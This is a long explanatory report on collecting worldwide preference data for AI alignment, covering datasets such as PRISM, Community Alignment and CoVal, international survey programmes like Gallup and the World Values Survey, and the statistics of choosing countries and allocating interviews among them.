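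To test whether the extra variety affects training, they took PRISM's questions and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best expressed particular values, such as traditional ones. They trained two Llama models on these choices and measured how often each trained model's answers expressed those values more strongly than the original model's. A result of 50% would mean that training had not moved the model towards those values. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, training towards traditional values scored between 53% and 59%, depending on the model and method. With deliberately varied answers from one model, it scored between 70% and 83%.

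No people took part in that experiment, so it shows what a very consistent participant could have taught a model. Real participants are less consistent, so PRISM's answers would probably have taught a model even less about their values. The remedy is also limited, because the varied answers are still a language model's idea of what a traditional person wants. Before the main survey, Meta ran a smaller study with about 200 people per country, who could write the answer they would have preferred. An organiser can use a pilot like this to find out what the model's four answers leave out.

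All 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment use varied answers. Two-thirds are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Users of the data can easily discard some of this information. To make the five countries easier to compare, for example, *PALMs* (2026) translated all the comparisons into English before training a separate model for each country.

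### What OpenAI's 80% means

The roughly 80% agreement in OpenAI's study is between participants' rankings and those of GPT-5 Thinking, which applied the Model Spec. Participants never read the Spec themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that another model might have ranked the replies differently.

GPT-5 had also learned from human preference data before it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may show only that the model is good at predicting which replies people like. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about the rules. The 80% also has to be compared with chance, which would be 50% if the figure counts pairs of replies.

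The 80% figure also may not hold for adults worldwide, because the participants opted in and all of them read English. A simple random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but that margin doesn't account for either limitation. Suppose one adult in five worldwide reads English well enough to take part, and 80% is right for that group. If everyone else agreed with the rules only half the time, the figure for all adults would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%, or 56%. The data provide no evidence favoring either 56% or 80% as the worldwide figure.

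The average could also hide differences among those who took part. If Americans, who were a third of the participants, agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the overall figure would still be 80%. OpenAI can infer that its model's reading of the rules usually matched this group's choices on prompts that OpenAI had picked. The disagreements are more useful, because a single participant can point out a problem with a rule whether or not she is typical of her country.

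CoVal also records the reasons behind the rankings. After participants ranked the replies, they rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained after cleaning. The average prompt had ratings from fewer than 17 people. Since a third of participants were in the United States, that works out to five or six Americans and about 11 people from the other 18 countries combined. This is far too few to tell what Kenyans or Indians want on any one prompt.

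The shorter version of CoVal keeps at most four criteria per prompt, favouring the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in their pool. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for the Islamic context that explains the practice there, but the short list leaves it out. Kenya and South Africa are the only African countries where OpenAI says its participants live, so few if any of the raters are likely to have lived in Senegal.

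Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria predict other people's choices. They recruited 297 newcomers from 31 countries, alongside 685 of the original participants, and showed them new answers to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria reflect more than the quirks of the people who wrote them. The scores were better at predicting the whole crowd's average ranking, with about three-quarters of the pairs correct. Averages are easier to predict because individual disagreements partly cancel out, but a developer needs to know about those disagreements before it sets one rule for everyone.

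### Who is missing

China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh have about 2.3 billion people, more than a quarter of the world's population. None of their residents took part in PRISM or Community Alignment, and OpenAI doesn't list any of the five among its participants' countries of residence. No Arab country appears in these three datasets either. The participants from sub-Saharan Africa are South Africans, some Kenyans, and one PRISM participant each in Tanzania and Lesotho.

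Newer datasets sometimes leave out countries that older ones included. Among the labellers of OpenAI's InstructGPT who answered a survey about themselves, 22% lived in Bangladesh and 22% in the Philippines, according to figures that Kirk and colleagues collected. That was only about four people from each country, and OpenAI had hired them as workers, not to represent anyone. PRISM, a later dataset with 1,500 people, included no residents of either country.

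Global Dialogues reaches further, with results for Indonesia, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa in its eighth round. But the round has only 1,041 participants, so the regional samples are small. The organisers report that most regions clearly prefer a future of guaranteed jobs to one of guaranteed income, while North America is about evenly split, at 47% to 41%. If the sample were proportional to world population, it would include fewer than 100 North Americans. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so North Americans may well prefer jobs as clearly as everyone else.

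Datasets published in 2026 have done little to fill these gaps:

- Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), in *Rushes*, recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of AI-generated story games. The participants were whoever played the games, and the choices show what keeps players interested, which may differ from how they think an AI should behave.
- *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked people when an AI should follow local custom and when it should follow the user's own preference. It had 200 participants from Prolific, in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US.
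- Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, generated artificial preferences for 20 countries from existing survey answers, an approach that belongs with the survey programmes in the next section.
- *PRISM-X* (2026) tested personalised chatbots by building on the original PRISM data, and so started from the same pool of people.

An organiser with 1,000 interviews can take the American, French, Italian, Brazilian and Indian comparisons from Community Alignment, preferably from the balanced subset, and conduct more of the new interviews in other countries. Participants' pay need not be the main obstacle, since PRISM's 1,500 participants cost about £14,850 at £9 an hour. Nigeria is missing from PRISM because Prolific had no eligible members there in late 2023. Prolific has since opened its panel to more countries for Global Dialogues, so a repeat of PRISM could now include some places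 the first one missed, though it would reach only people who have joined the panel.

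## Using global survey programmes as a model or as data

The World Values Survey has interviewed people in China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh, the five large countries missing from PRISM and Community Alignment. It is one of several programmes that have surveyed people for decades in places without a usable list of residents. An organiser can copy their methods or use the answers they have collected to test or train a model.

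### Four programmes

Gallup's World Poll covers the most countries. It conducted 143,459 interviews in 2025, according to the *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity that adds its own questions to the poll. The World Values Survey is a network of academics that dates from 1981. In Europe it shares the work and a core set of questions with a sister programme, the European Values Study, whose *Cooperation agreement* (2023) sets the terms.

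Pew Research Center has conducted more than 800,000 interviews in over 110 countries, according to its *International Surveys*. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results of the AI questions in Pew's spring 2025 round. Afrobarometer, a research network that works in more than 30 African countries, describes its methods in *Sampling principles and weighting*.

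| Programme | Countries | Interviews in each | Eligible people | Mode | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup World Poll | 140 in 2025 | Usually about 1,000; over 3,000 in China and India | Residents aged 15 and over | Face-to-face in 93, phone in 46, web in China | Twice a year to every two years, depending on the country |
| World Values Survey and European Values Study | 92 in the joint 2017–2022 data | Typically 1,200 or more | Residents aged 18 and over | Mostly face-to-face | About every five years; every nine in Europe |
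| Pew Global Attitudes Survey | 25 in 2025 | About 1,200 on average outside the US | Adults | Phone in 13, face-to-face in 10, standing panels in Australia and the US | About once a year |
| Afrobarometer | 34 in the round that ended in 2021 | 1,200 or 2,400 | Citizens aged 18 and over | Face-to-face | Every two to three years |

Survey programmes differ even in who is eligible. A Zimbabwean citizen living in Johannesburg could appear in Gallup's South African sample but not in Afrobarometer's.

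### From a map to one person

To complete 1,000 interviews in a country with no list of addresses, Gallup draws 100 to 125 small areas at random and conducts eight or ten interviews in each. If a recent census gives local population counts, Gallup first divides the country by region or population size, then draws areas so that one with twice the people is twice as likely to be chosen. If it has little more than the names of villages, every village within a region has the same chance.

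In a random route, a supervisor picks a starting address. The interviewer stands with their back to its entrance, turns right and tries every third household. A one-room flat counts as a household if it has its own cooking facilities, and so does a home where people cook on a small fire in the courtyard.

The interviewer lists everyone in the household aged 15 or over, and a tablet picks one of them at random. If that person is out, the interviewer comes back later and must not interview anyone else in the home. Without this rule, the sample would include too many people who are at home during the day. According to Pew Research Center (2012), its interviewers have used a printed grid to select the respondent, or asked for the adult with the most recent birthday. Afrobarometer's interviewers alternate between men and women from one household to the next.

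Grouping interviews saves money, because one trip to a village yields eight interviews instead of one. Afrobarometer (2022) calls the saving drastic. But neighbours tend to think alike, so each extra interview in the same village adds less information. The design effect, the factor by which this inflates the variance, is

design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × r

where c is the number of interviews in each area and r measures how alike neighbours' answers are. With 10 interviews per area and r = 0.1, the example that Lloyd's Register Foundation gives, the design effect is 1.9. The effective sample size of 1,000 interviews is then 1,000 ÷ 1.9, or about 526, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 4.3 points. Weighting usually widens it further. Afrobarometer quotes a margin of 2.8 points for 1,200 interviews, which is the figure for a simple random sample. With eight interviews per area and the same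 r, it would be about 3.7.

The World Values Survey sets its targets as effective sample sizes: 1,200 in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than 2 million people and 1,500 in very large or diverse ones. National teams don't always seem to allow for clustering. The Serbian team interviewed 1,210 people through a multi-stage design, which would meet the 1,200 target only if clustering and weighting barely reduced the effective sample size. The Mexican team spread 1,741 interviews over 496 places, an average of fewer than four in each. If answers from the same place correlate at r = 0.1, those interviews are equivalent to almost 1,400 independent ones.

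Guidelines from the University of Michigan recommend letting methods differ between countries as long as selection is random in each. New Zealand law, for example, requires eligible voters to enrol, so the World Values Survey team there could select people from the electoral roll and post them questionnaires.

### Refusals and gaps

Gallup interviews by phone where at least 80% of people can be reached that way or where phone surveys are customary. It dials random numbers or uses a nationally representative list. In 2025 the median response rate was 3% across 17 countries in northern and western Europe, 4% in eastern Asia and 12% in the United States and Canada. In eastern Africa, where nearly all interviews were face-to-face, it was 72%.

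Online panels have the weakest coverage in many of the countries where people are most willing to take part in door-to-door surveys. A low response rate leaves more room for selection error, though it doesn't prove that a sample is skewed.

Replacing people who refuse can hide nonresponse. Gallup's interviewers move on to another household after a refusal. Earlier World Values Survey rules, kept in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), banned replacements in countries with fully random designs and required as many callbacks as funds allowed.

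Gallup's poll is the most extensive, but its largest gap is China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. The company collected no data there in 2022, according to Gallup's *The Wellbeing for Planet Earth Foundation*. In 2025 it used an opt-in online panel with quotas for age, gender, region and education, which is the same kind of sample an AI developer has. It then weighted the answers, partly by comparing the panel's members with people from its earlier Chinese surveys.

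Politics also limits what interviewers can ask. In at least seven countries in 2025, including Morocco, Niger and Tajikistan, Gallup left out a question about whether the government cares about people's wellbeing. In Saudi Arabia it also dropped five questions about discrimination. A developer that asks people how a chatbot should discuss rulers or religion may face the same limits.

### What a developer can copy

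Some of these practices cost almost nothing. A developer can plan using effective sample sizes, pick a random member of each household in a phone survey, and record which questions it left out and where. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* lists the sample size, dates, languages, mode, exclusions and margin of error for every country, and any developer could publish the same table. When combining countries, Gallup weights each one by its population aged 15 and over. Without this weighting, a sample of 500 Jamaicans would count a sixth as much as a sample of 3,000 Indians, which is far more than Jamaica's share of the population.

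Doorstep interviews are harder for a developer to copy. Gallup conducts 1,000 interviews in an ordinary country, as many as a developer might conduct for the whole world. Afrobarometer has a partner organisation in each country, which usually trains interviewers for five days (*Surveys and methods*). World Values Survey teams raise much of their own money, and funds are so scarce that, under the European Values Study agreement, separate teams in one country are not to approach the same funder between 2025 and 2027.

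A developer can instead pay for space in an existing survey. Lloyd's Register Foundation has about ten minutes of Gallup's interview, and Microsoft is Gallup's partner for the AI questions in the 2026 World Poll, as Lau and Nugroho note. This gives the developer a sample it could not recruit itself, but only for short questions an interviewer can read aloud. Ranking four long chatbot replies, as OpenAI's participants did, would take too long and be impractical by phone.

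### What Pew asked about AI

Pew's 2025 survey is the easiest to reuse because its questions are about AI. Interviewers described AI as technology designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard about it. They then asked whether its growing use in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Finally, they asked how far people trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively.

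In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States. The share who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable than the individual figures, because the survey method varied with national wealth. Pew phoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries. It sent interviewers to homes in India, Indonesia, Israel, Turkey, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. In the United States, it used a panel recruited from random postal addresses, and nearly all respondents answered online. People may give more agreeable answers to an interviewer in person than they would online.

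The share of respondents who gave no answer on excitement and concern ranged from 1% to 6% in the countries surveyed by phone and from 5% to 26% in those surveyed face to face. Familiarity with AI probably explains more of that gap than the interviewer does. In India, only 46% had heard even a little about AI, yet 74% said how they felt about it, so at least 28% were reacting mainly to the one-sentence description they had just heard. The equivalent figure in Kenya is about 42%. Gallup avoids this problem by not asking people unfamiliar with AI, but that leaves them out of the results.

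None of Pew's questions covers how an AI system should behave. A developer can learn from Pew's data that Indians trust their government to regulate AI, but not how Indians want a chatbot to answer someone who asks whether to leave a marriage. To get closer to such questions, researchers have used survey answers about family, religion and politics.

### Survey questions as a test

GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2023, turned questions from Pew and the World Values Survey into a test of language models. It works in four steps:

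1. Collect multiple-choice questions that people in several countries have answered.
2. For each question and country, calculate the share of people who chose each option.
3. Give a model the same question and options, and record the probability it assigns to each.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of shares.

The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and M the average of the two, then

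distance = √(½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M))

where KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) over the options. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 60% of people in a country answer yes and the model gives yes a probability of 90%, M is 75% and the distance is about 0.30.

Durmus and colleagues found that the model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country moved its answers towards that country's, but the new answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak the language.

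Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, ran a version of the test on four small models, with 2,088 questions and 131 countries. When they told the models only which country to answer for, the average distance was between 0.32 and 0.42. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.29 when they had a model invent people of various ages, religions and education levels and combined the predicted answers. Counting every invented group equally worked slightly better than weighting the groups by their estimated share of the population, so invented respondents don't behave like a sample, in which correct weights should help.

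A model can score well on this test without behaving well. If a country is split 60–40 on abortion, a model scores perfectly by reproducing that split, even though most people there might want a chatbot that explains both positions and takes neither. The test can show that a model's answers resemble those of one part of the world, but not what a developer should do about it.

### Survey answers as training data

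PLURAL converts individual people's survey answers into preferences between chatbot replies. Agarwal and colleagues started from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 they judged to be about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services.

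Agarwal and colleagues then picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person and question group, a language model received the person's background and answers and wrote five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice. It wrote two replies to each situation, one in line with the survey answers and one against them. A second step expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. They report roughly 500,000 examples in total, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 question groups and five situations gives 410,000.

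To test the data, they trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries. Another model rated the copies' answers to 900 dilemmas on nine traits, such as competitiveness and respect for hierarchy, using a scale from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with national scores from GLOBE, a study of culture based on more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training cut the average error by 15.7% for Japan and by up to 27.7% for India, where it fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points. Just telling the model the user's country cut the error by at most 6.3%.

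The survey answers themselves seem to matter. Training on 5,000 examples based on real Indians' survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for 5,000 examples based on invented Indian characters.

In a blind evaluation, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan read pairs of replies and chose the one more typical of values in their country. They chose the PLURAL model's reply over the untrained model's about 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. The 58% rate in Brazil was not clearly different from chance. Participants chose the PLURAL model's reply over that of a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

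These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the evaluators saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. About three-quarters of the evaluators were men, and nobody over 60 took part in India or Brazil. Agarwal and colleagues used existing survey data to train models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but could not test them with people there because Prolific, the online panel they recruited from, had too few members in either country.

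### From an attitude to a chatbot reply

The weakest step is inferring a preference about AI from a survey answer. In one PLURAL example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply advises against it. The survey respondent had presumably said something about strikes in general, and a language model added the accidents. Someone who disapproves of strikes might still join that one, or might want a chatbot to explain the legal risks and leave the decision to them.

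The problem is more serious when the attitude is harmful. When a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, the method produced replies that justify it, but someone who accepts bribery as a fact of life may not want an AI to recommend it. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the survey answers, but this doesn't show that the respondents would have preferred those replies.

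Survey answers also go out of date. Most of the interviews behind PLURAL took place between 2017 and 2022, before chatbots were widely used. Newer data will come from the World Values Survey's current wave, which runs from 2024 to 2026, and the European one, which runs from 2026 to 2028. Answers about technology go out of date faster than answers about religious belief, which changes slowly.

Averaging can erase disagreement within a country. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained models on the median World Values Survey answer to each question. If 51% of people choose 3 on a ten-point scale and 49% choose 8, the median is 3, and the model learns nothing about the second group. Qi and colleagues also found that someone with access to a model trained on regional averages could often tell which region a record came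 from, which is a risk for groups whose views are unwelcome at home.

PLURAL does better here because it keeps each respondent's answers separate. But training one model per country still pushes each model towards a single national character, and it also understates the differences between countries. The five trained models differed from one another only 18% as much as the countries' real scores did. A sample of 100 people can match a country's mix of ages and education, but its margin of error is still about 10 points.

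Agarwal and colleagues defend the approach for its reach, which they call "beyond what any feasible annotation effort could achieve". They are right about coverage. No AI developer has collected preferences from random samples in 92 countries, and the surveys include people who have never been online. For a country such as Pakistan, the realistic alternative is currently often a model's guess, and real answers about family and religion are better than that. But the surveys asked about other things, and having more answers doesn't strengthen their link to chatbot replies.

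The World Values Survey releases its data free of charge but only for non-commercial use, so a developer would probably need permission before training a commercial product on it.

An organiser with 1,000 interviews could test whether people's survey answers predict which chatbot replies they prefer. The organiser would ask a few hundred people in several countries the original survey questions, generate pairs of replies from their answers, and have the same people choose between them. If they pick the predicted reply 80% of the time, survey answers can reasonably stand in for preference data where none exist. If the figure is close to 50%, the rate expected by chance, the organiser will have to ask people about the chatbot itself.

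## Choosing countries and dividing the interviews among them

The best number of countries depends largely on how much people's answers differ from one country to the next. An organiser with 1,000 interviews could hold 500 in each of two countries, but that would leave out most of the world. Holding five in each of 200 countries would mean spending nearly the whole budget on translators, lawyers and local partners.

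### How much countries differ

If opinion divided in the same way everywhere, one country could stand in for all the others. If everyone within a country agreed, one interview in each would be enough. Researchers measure where a question lies between these extremes with the intraclass correlation:

ρ = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

This ρ is unrelated to the one in Meng's formula. If the world splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, a ρ of 0.1 means that national percentages typically differ from the worldwide figure by about 16 points.

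*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared how much importance people attach to values such as tradition and achievement. Its largest dataset covered 84,887 people in 62 countries, and it found more agreement than disagreement between countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) summarizes these results as showing that country explains on average only 2–12% of the differences between individuals.

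The share of variation in answers explained by country depends heavily on the topic. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, put 281 statements to students in 33 countries. Country explained 12% of the variation on average, with 8% for values and 34% for religious belief and practice. The average fell to 10% when they corrected for personal habits in using the answer scale, such as always choosing high numbers.

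Students are an unusual group, but surveys of the general public give a similar picture. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) analysed 243 questions from the World Values Survey. Country explained 9% of the variation in answers about science and technology, 26% about religion and 31% about sexuality. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), country explained about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, though the study covered only nine countries, too few to estimate this share precisely.

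Answers about chatbot replies may vary more between countries than answers about abstract values. Hanel and colleagues asked people in Brazil, India and the UK, most of them students, to describe situations in which a value matters. The typical examples differed between countries, although people in a second study could usually match another country's examples to the right value. So two people can care equally about honesty and still want different replies from a chatbot. But Meta's survey found little variation between its five countries on everyday requests. An organiser who plans to ask about religion or sex should assume a ρ closer to 0.3 than to 0.1.

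### The best number of interviews in each country

Suppose that starting work in a country costs C, which pays for translation, legal advice, a local partner and a pilot, and that each interview then costs c. With m countries chosen at random and n interviews in each, the variance of the overall average is

variance = σ² × (ρ ÷ m + (1 − ρ) ÷ (m × n))

and the cost is m × (C + c × n). The first term in the variance comes from the luck of which countries are in the sample, and only more countries can reduce it. The second comes from the luck of which people answer.

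The best n makes variance × cost as small as possible. The number of countries cancels out of that product, and only two parts of what remains depend on n. One, ρ × c × n, rises with every extra interview, and the other, (1 − ρ) × C ÷ n, falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

n = √((C ÷ c) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

If a new country costs $10,000 and an interview costs $10, the cost ratio is 1,000. With ρ = 0.1, the best number of interviews per country is √(1,000 × 9), or about 95.

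| Topic | Share of variation between countries | Best number of interviews per country |
|---|---|---|
| Support for military AI | 4.8% | 141 |
| Values, among students | 8% | 107 |
| Science and technology | 9% | 101 |
| Religion | 26% | 53 |
| Sexuality | 31% | 47 |

With $200,000, the organiser could interview 95 people in each of 18 countries, or 1,000 in each of ten. The second plan has nearly six times as many interviews and gives a more precise estimate for each country, but because it covers fewer countries, its margin of error for the overall average is 9.8 points, compared with 7.6 for the first.

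The organiser doesn't need to hit 95 interviews per country exactly. Halving or doubling that number raises the variance for a given budget by only about 4%, while 1,000 per country raises it by 68%. The cost of adding a country relative to the cost of an interview matters more. An online exercise run only in English might add a country for the price of 100 interviews, but it saves that money by leaving out everyone who doesn't read English. The best number per country would then be 30.

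### Which countries have to be included

The formula assumes that the organiser draws countries at random from a long list and counts each one equally, so it treats India and Jamaica alike. An average over the world's people weights each country by its population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so if they answer 20 points differently from everyone else, leaving China out shifts the worldwide figure by 3.4 points. With the same difference in answers, leaving out Jamaica, which has fewer than 3 million people, would shift it by less than a hundredth of a point.

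The usual solution in survey statistics is to include the largest units with certainty and draw the rest at random. For ten countries, using United Nations population estimates for 2025, it works like this:

1. Divide the world's 8.23 billion people by ten, which gives 823 million.
2. Include every country with more people than that. These are India, with 1.46 billion, and China, with 1.42 billion.
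3. Divide the remaining 5.35 billion people by the eight remaining places, which gives 669 million. No other country is that large. If one were, it would come in too, and the organiser would divide again.
4. Draw eight of the other countries at random, giving each a chance proportional to its population. Ghana, with about 35 million people, has a chance of about 5%.

With 1,000 interviews, India gets 178, China gets 172, and each of the other eight countries gets about 81. Everyone in the world then has roughly the same chance of selection, so the organiser doesn't need to weight by country. If the sample covers 20 countries instead of ten, the United States is also certain to be selected, and Indonesia is almost certain to be.

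If ρ is 0.1, the worldwide margin for the ten-country design is about 7.7 points, instead of the 3.1 that people usually quote for 1,000 interviews. Most of the 7.7 points comes from the draw of the eight countries. Spreading the same 1,000 interviews over 20 countries would cut the margin to about 5.4 points.

In practice, organisers choose countries by hand. Saucier and colleagues ranked countries by their shares of world population and economic output, then looked for university staff who would hand out flyers. Their 33 countries had 67% of the world's people, but the researchers found no such staff in Iran, Pakistan or Nigeria.

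Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network, surveyed 36,344 people in 30 countries in 2023. It wanted the list to span different regions, have a majority of lower-middle-income countries, and include members of groups such as the G20 and the Vulnerable 20, whose members are exposed to climate change. It could choose only countries with good online coverage and a capable local survey company. The final list included the United Arab Emirates but not Indonesia, the fourth most populous country.

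Choosing by hand is sensible when the organiser can afford only a few countries, because a random draw of eight might include none from Latin America. The organiser then can't calculate a margin of error that accounts for the countries left out, but can report how many people live in them. The ten largest countries have 57% of the world's population and the 20 largest have nearly 70%. A survey described in *Supplementary material. Gallup 60C 2020 Responsibility* (2024) covered 85% of the population with 60 countries. If the 30% of people outside the 20 largest countries answered ten points differently from the people in them, a survey of those 20 would be off by three points for the world as a whole.

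The choice of countries can also change which topics seem most divisive worldwide. When Palikot, Haas and Kryś added the European Values Study to their data, the number of countries rose from 59 to 88, and most of the new ones were European. How much answers to each question varied in one set of countries correlated only moderately, at 0.60, with how much they varied in the other.

### Results for each country need more interviews

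Ninety-five interviews per country are enough for a worldwide average but too few to describe any one country. Even with random selection, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for each country and about 14 for the difference between two countries. The organiser needs about 390 interviews in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between them.

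This is why the number of places an organiser wants to report on separately largely determines the size of the survey. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program, which runs large household surveys in lower-income countries, bases its sample sizes on the number of areas it will report separately, the precision it needs and its budget, according to *DHS Survey Design*. An organiser with 2,000 interviews can report on five countries separately or estimate a worldwide average from 20. Organisers who choose the worldwide average often publish a ranking of all 20 countries as well, much of which is noise.

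### When a country restricts surveys

Some of the countries that matter most for the average are hard to survey. Under Chinese rules from 2004, a foreign organisation has to hire a licensed local agency, and social surveys need official approval in advance. North Korea permits no independent surveys at all.

A common response is to set a regional quota that people from any country in the region can fill, like some of the quotas Banks describes for Global Dialogues. But China has about 85% of East Asia's population, so if an East Asian quota is filled in Japan and South Korea, most of the respondents are standing in for people in China.

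The substitution reduces the error only if people in Japan and South Korea resemble people in China more than people elsewhere do. They may do so on family obligations but not on politics. Of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, South Korea had the smallest share of people more concerned than excited about AI. An organiser who used South Koreans to fill China's places would be assuming that the share is similarly low in China.

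It is more honest to leave the country out and narrow the target population, for example to adults outside China. The organiser can also calculate how much the missing country could change the worldwide result. If 83% of the population lives outside China and 60% of them prefer the cautious answer, the worldwide figure is 50% if nobody in China prefers it and 67% if everybody does. The range is wide because it covers every possible result in China. An opt-in sample from a Chinese panel, like the one Gallup used in 2025, could narrow the range, as long as the organiser reports that sample separately. Where a regional quota is unavoidable, capping each country's share of the interviews keeps a small neighbour from filling most of the quota.

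### Four rules for dividing the interviews

Once the list of countries is final, the organiser has to divide the interviews among them. Each country has a share q of the population and gets n_c of the n interviews. S is the standard deviation of answers within the country. The variance of the worldwide average is then the sum over countries of

q² × S² ÷ n_c

Equal allocation gives every country the same number of interviews. If opinion is about equally divided everywhere, this makes the largest national margin of error as small as possible, because moving an interview from one country to another widens the margin in the country that loses it.

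Neyman allocation makes the worldwide average as precise as possible. At the best division, moving one interview from any country to any other brings no gain, so q² × S² ÷ n_c² has to be the same everywhere. That gives

n_c = n × (q × S) ÷ (sum of q × S over all countries)

The rule is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, though Alexander Tschuprow published it earlier, in 1923. A country gets more interviews if it has more people or they disagree more. For yes-or-no questions, differences in disagreement usually have little effect, because S is 0.5 when a country splits evenly and still 0.4 when it splits 80–20. A survey also asks many questions, and S is different for each. If interviews cost more in some countries, the rule divides q × S by the square root of the price, so a country where they cost four times as much gets half as many.

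If S is the same everywhere, Neyman's rule becomes proportional allocation, n_c = n × q. Proportional allocation is therefore close to the best choice for an organiser who cares only about the worldwide average.

The statistician Michael Bankier proposed power allocation in 1988 for surveys that need good national and local figures at once. It minimises the squared relative errors of the local figures, added up after multiplying each error by the area's size raised to a power a. If relative spread is similar everywhere, the result is

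n_c = n × q^a ÷ (sum of q^a over all countries)

Setting a = 1 gives proportional allocation, a = 0 gives equal allocation, and a = ½ gives square-root allocation, in which a country with four times the population gets twice the interviews.

*Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* (Molefe and Clark, 2015) describes a related method. The organiser sets each area's importance to its population raised to a power between 0 and 2, and gives the overall average a separate priority. If the overall average gets no extra priority and S is equal everywhere, a power of 1 gives the square-root rule. No theorem determines the power, so the organiser has to choose it.

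A simpler compromise is to give each country a weighted average of its proportional and equal shares of the interviews, for example with half the weight on each. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) credits this rule to Costa, Satorra and Ventura.

### What each rule costs

Dividing interviews unevenly has a price, because the organiser then has to weight the answers. If p is a country's share of the sample, each of its respondents gets a weight of q ÷ p. Putting n_c = n × p into the variance above, with the same S everywhere, gives S² ÷ n multiplied by

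design effect = sum of q² ÷ p over all countries

The design effect is 1 when every p equals q and larger otherwise. Hadfield points out that having too few people from a country reduces precision more than having too many. A country with 10% of the population adds 0.2 to the sum if it has 5% of the sample, and 0.05 if it has 20%.

The table compares five ways to divide 2,000 interviews among four countries with populations of 1,400, 350, 200 and 50 million. The fifth column gives the effective sample size for an average over people, and the last column gives it for an average that counts each country equally.

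| Rule | Interviews, from largest country to smallest | Margin in largest | Margin in smallest | Effective size, people | Effective size, countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,400, 350, 200, 50 | ±2.6 | ±13.9 | 2,000 | 560 |
| Proportional, at least 200 each | 1,280, 320, 200, 200 | ±2.7 | ±6.9 | 1,881 | 1,151 |
| Square-root | 967, 484, 366, 183 | ±3.2 | ±7.2 | 1,665 | 1,416 |
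| Half proportional, half equal | 950, 425, 350, 275 | ±3.2 | ±5.9 | 1,616 | 1,616 |
| Equal | 500, 500, 500, 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.4 | 941 | 2,000 |

The four countries have 0.7, 0.175, 0.1 and 0.025 of the population, and equal allocation gives each 0.25 of the sample. The squares of the population shares add up to 0.53125, and dividing by 0.25 gives 2.125. The effective sample size is therefore 2,000 ÷ 2.125, or about 941.

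Proportional allocation leaves only 50 people in the smallest country, which gives a margin of error of 14 points, too wide for most purposes. The square-root rule halves that margin and keeps an effective size of 1,665. A minimum of 200 does slightly better for the smallest country and keeps 1,881, but it gives the two middle countries fewer interviews than the square-root rule does. A minimum suits an organiser who mainly wants to avoid uselessly small national samples. The square-root rule is better when the middle-sized countries matter as well.

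These figures assume a simple random sample in each country. If interviewers work in clusters with the design effect of 1.9 from the earlier village example, the two design effects multiply, and the square-root sample has an effective size of about 876 interviews.

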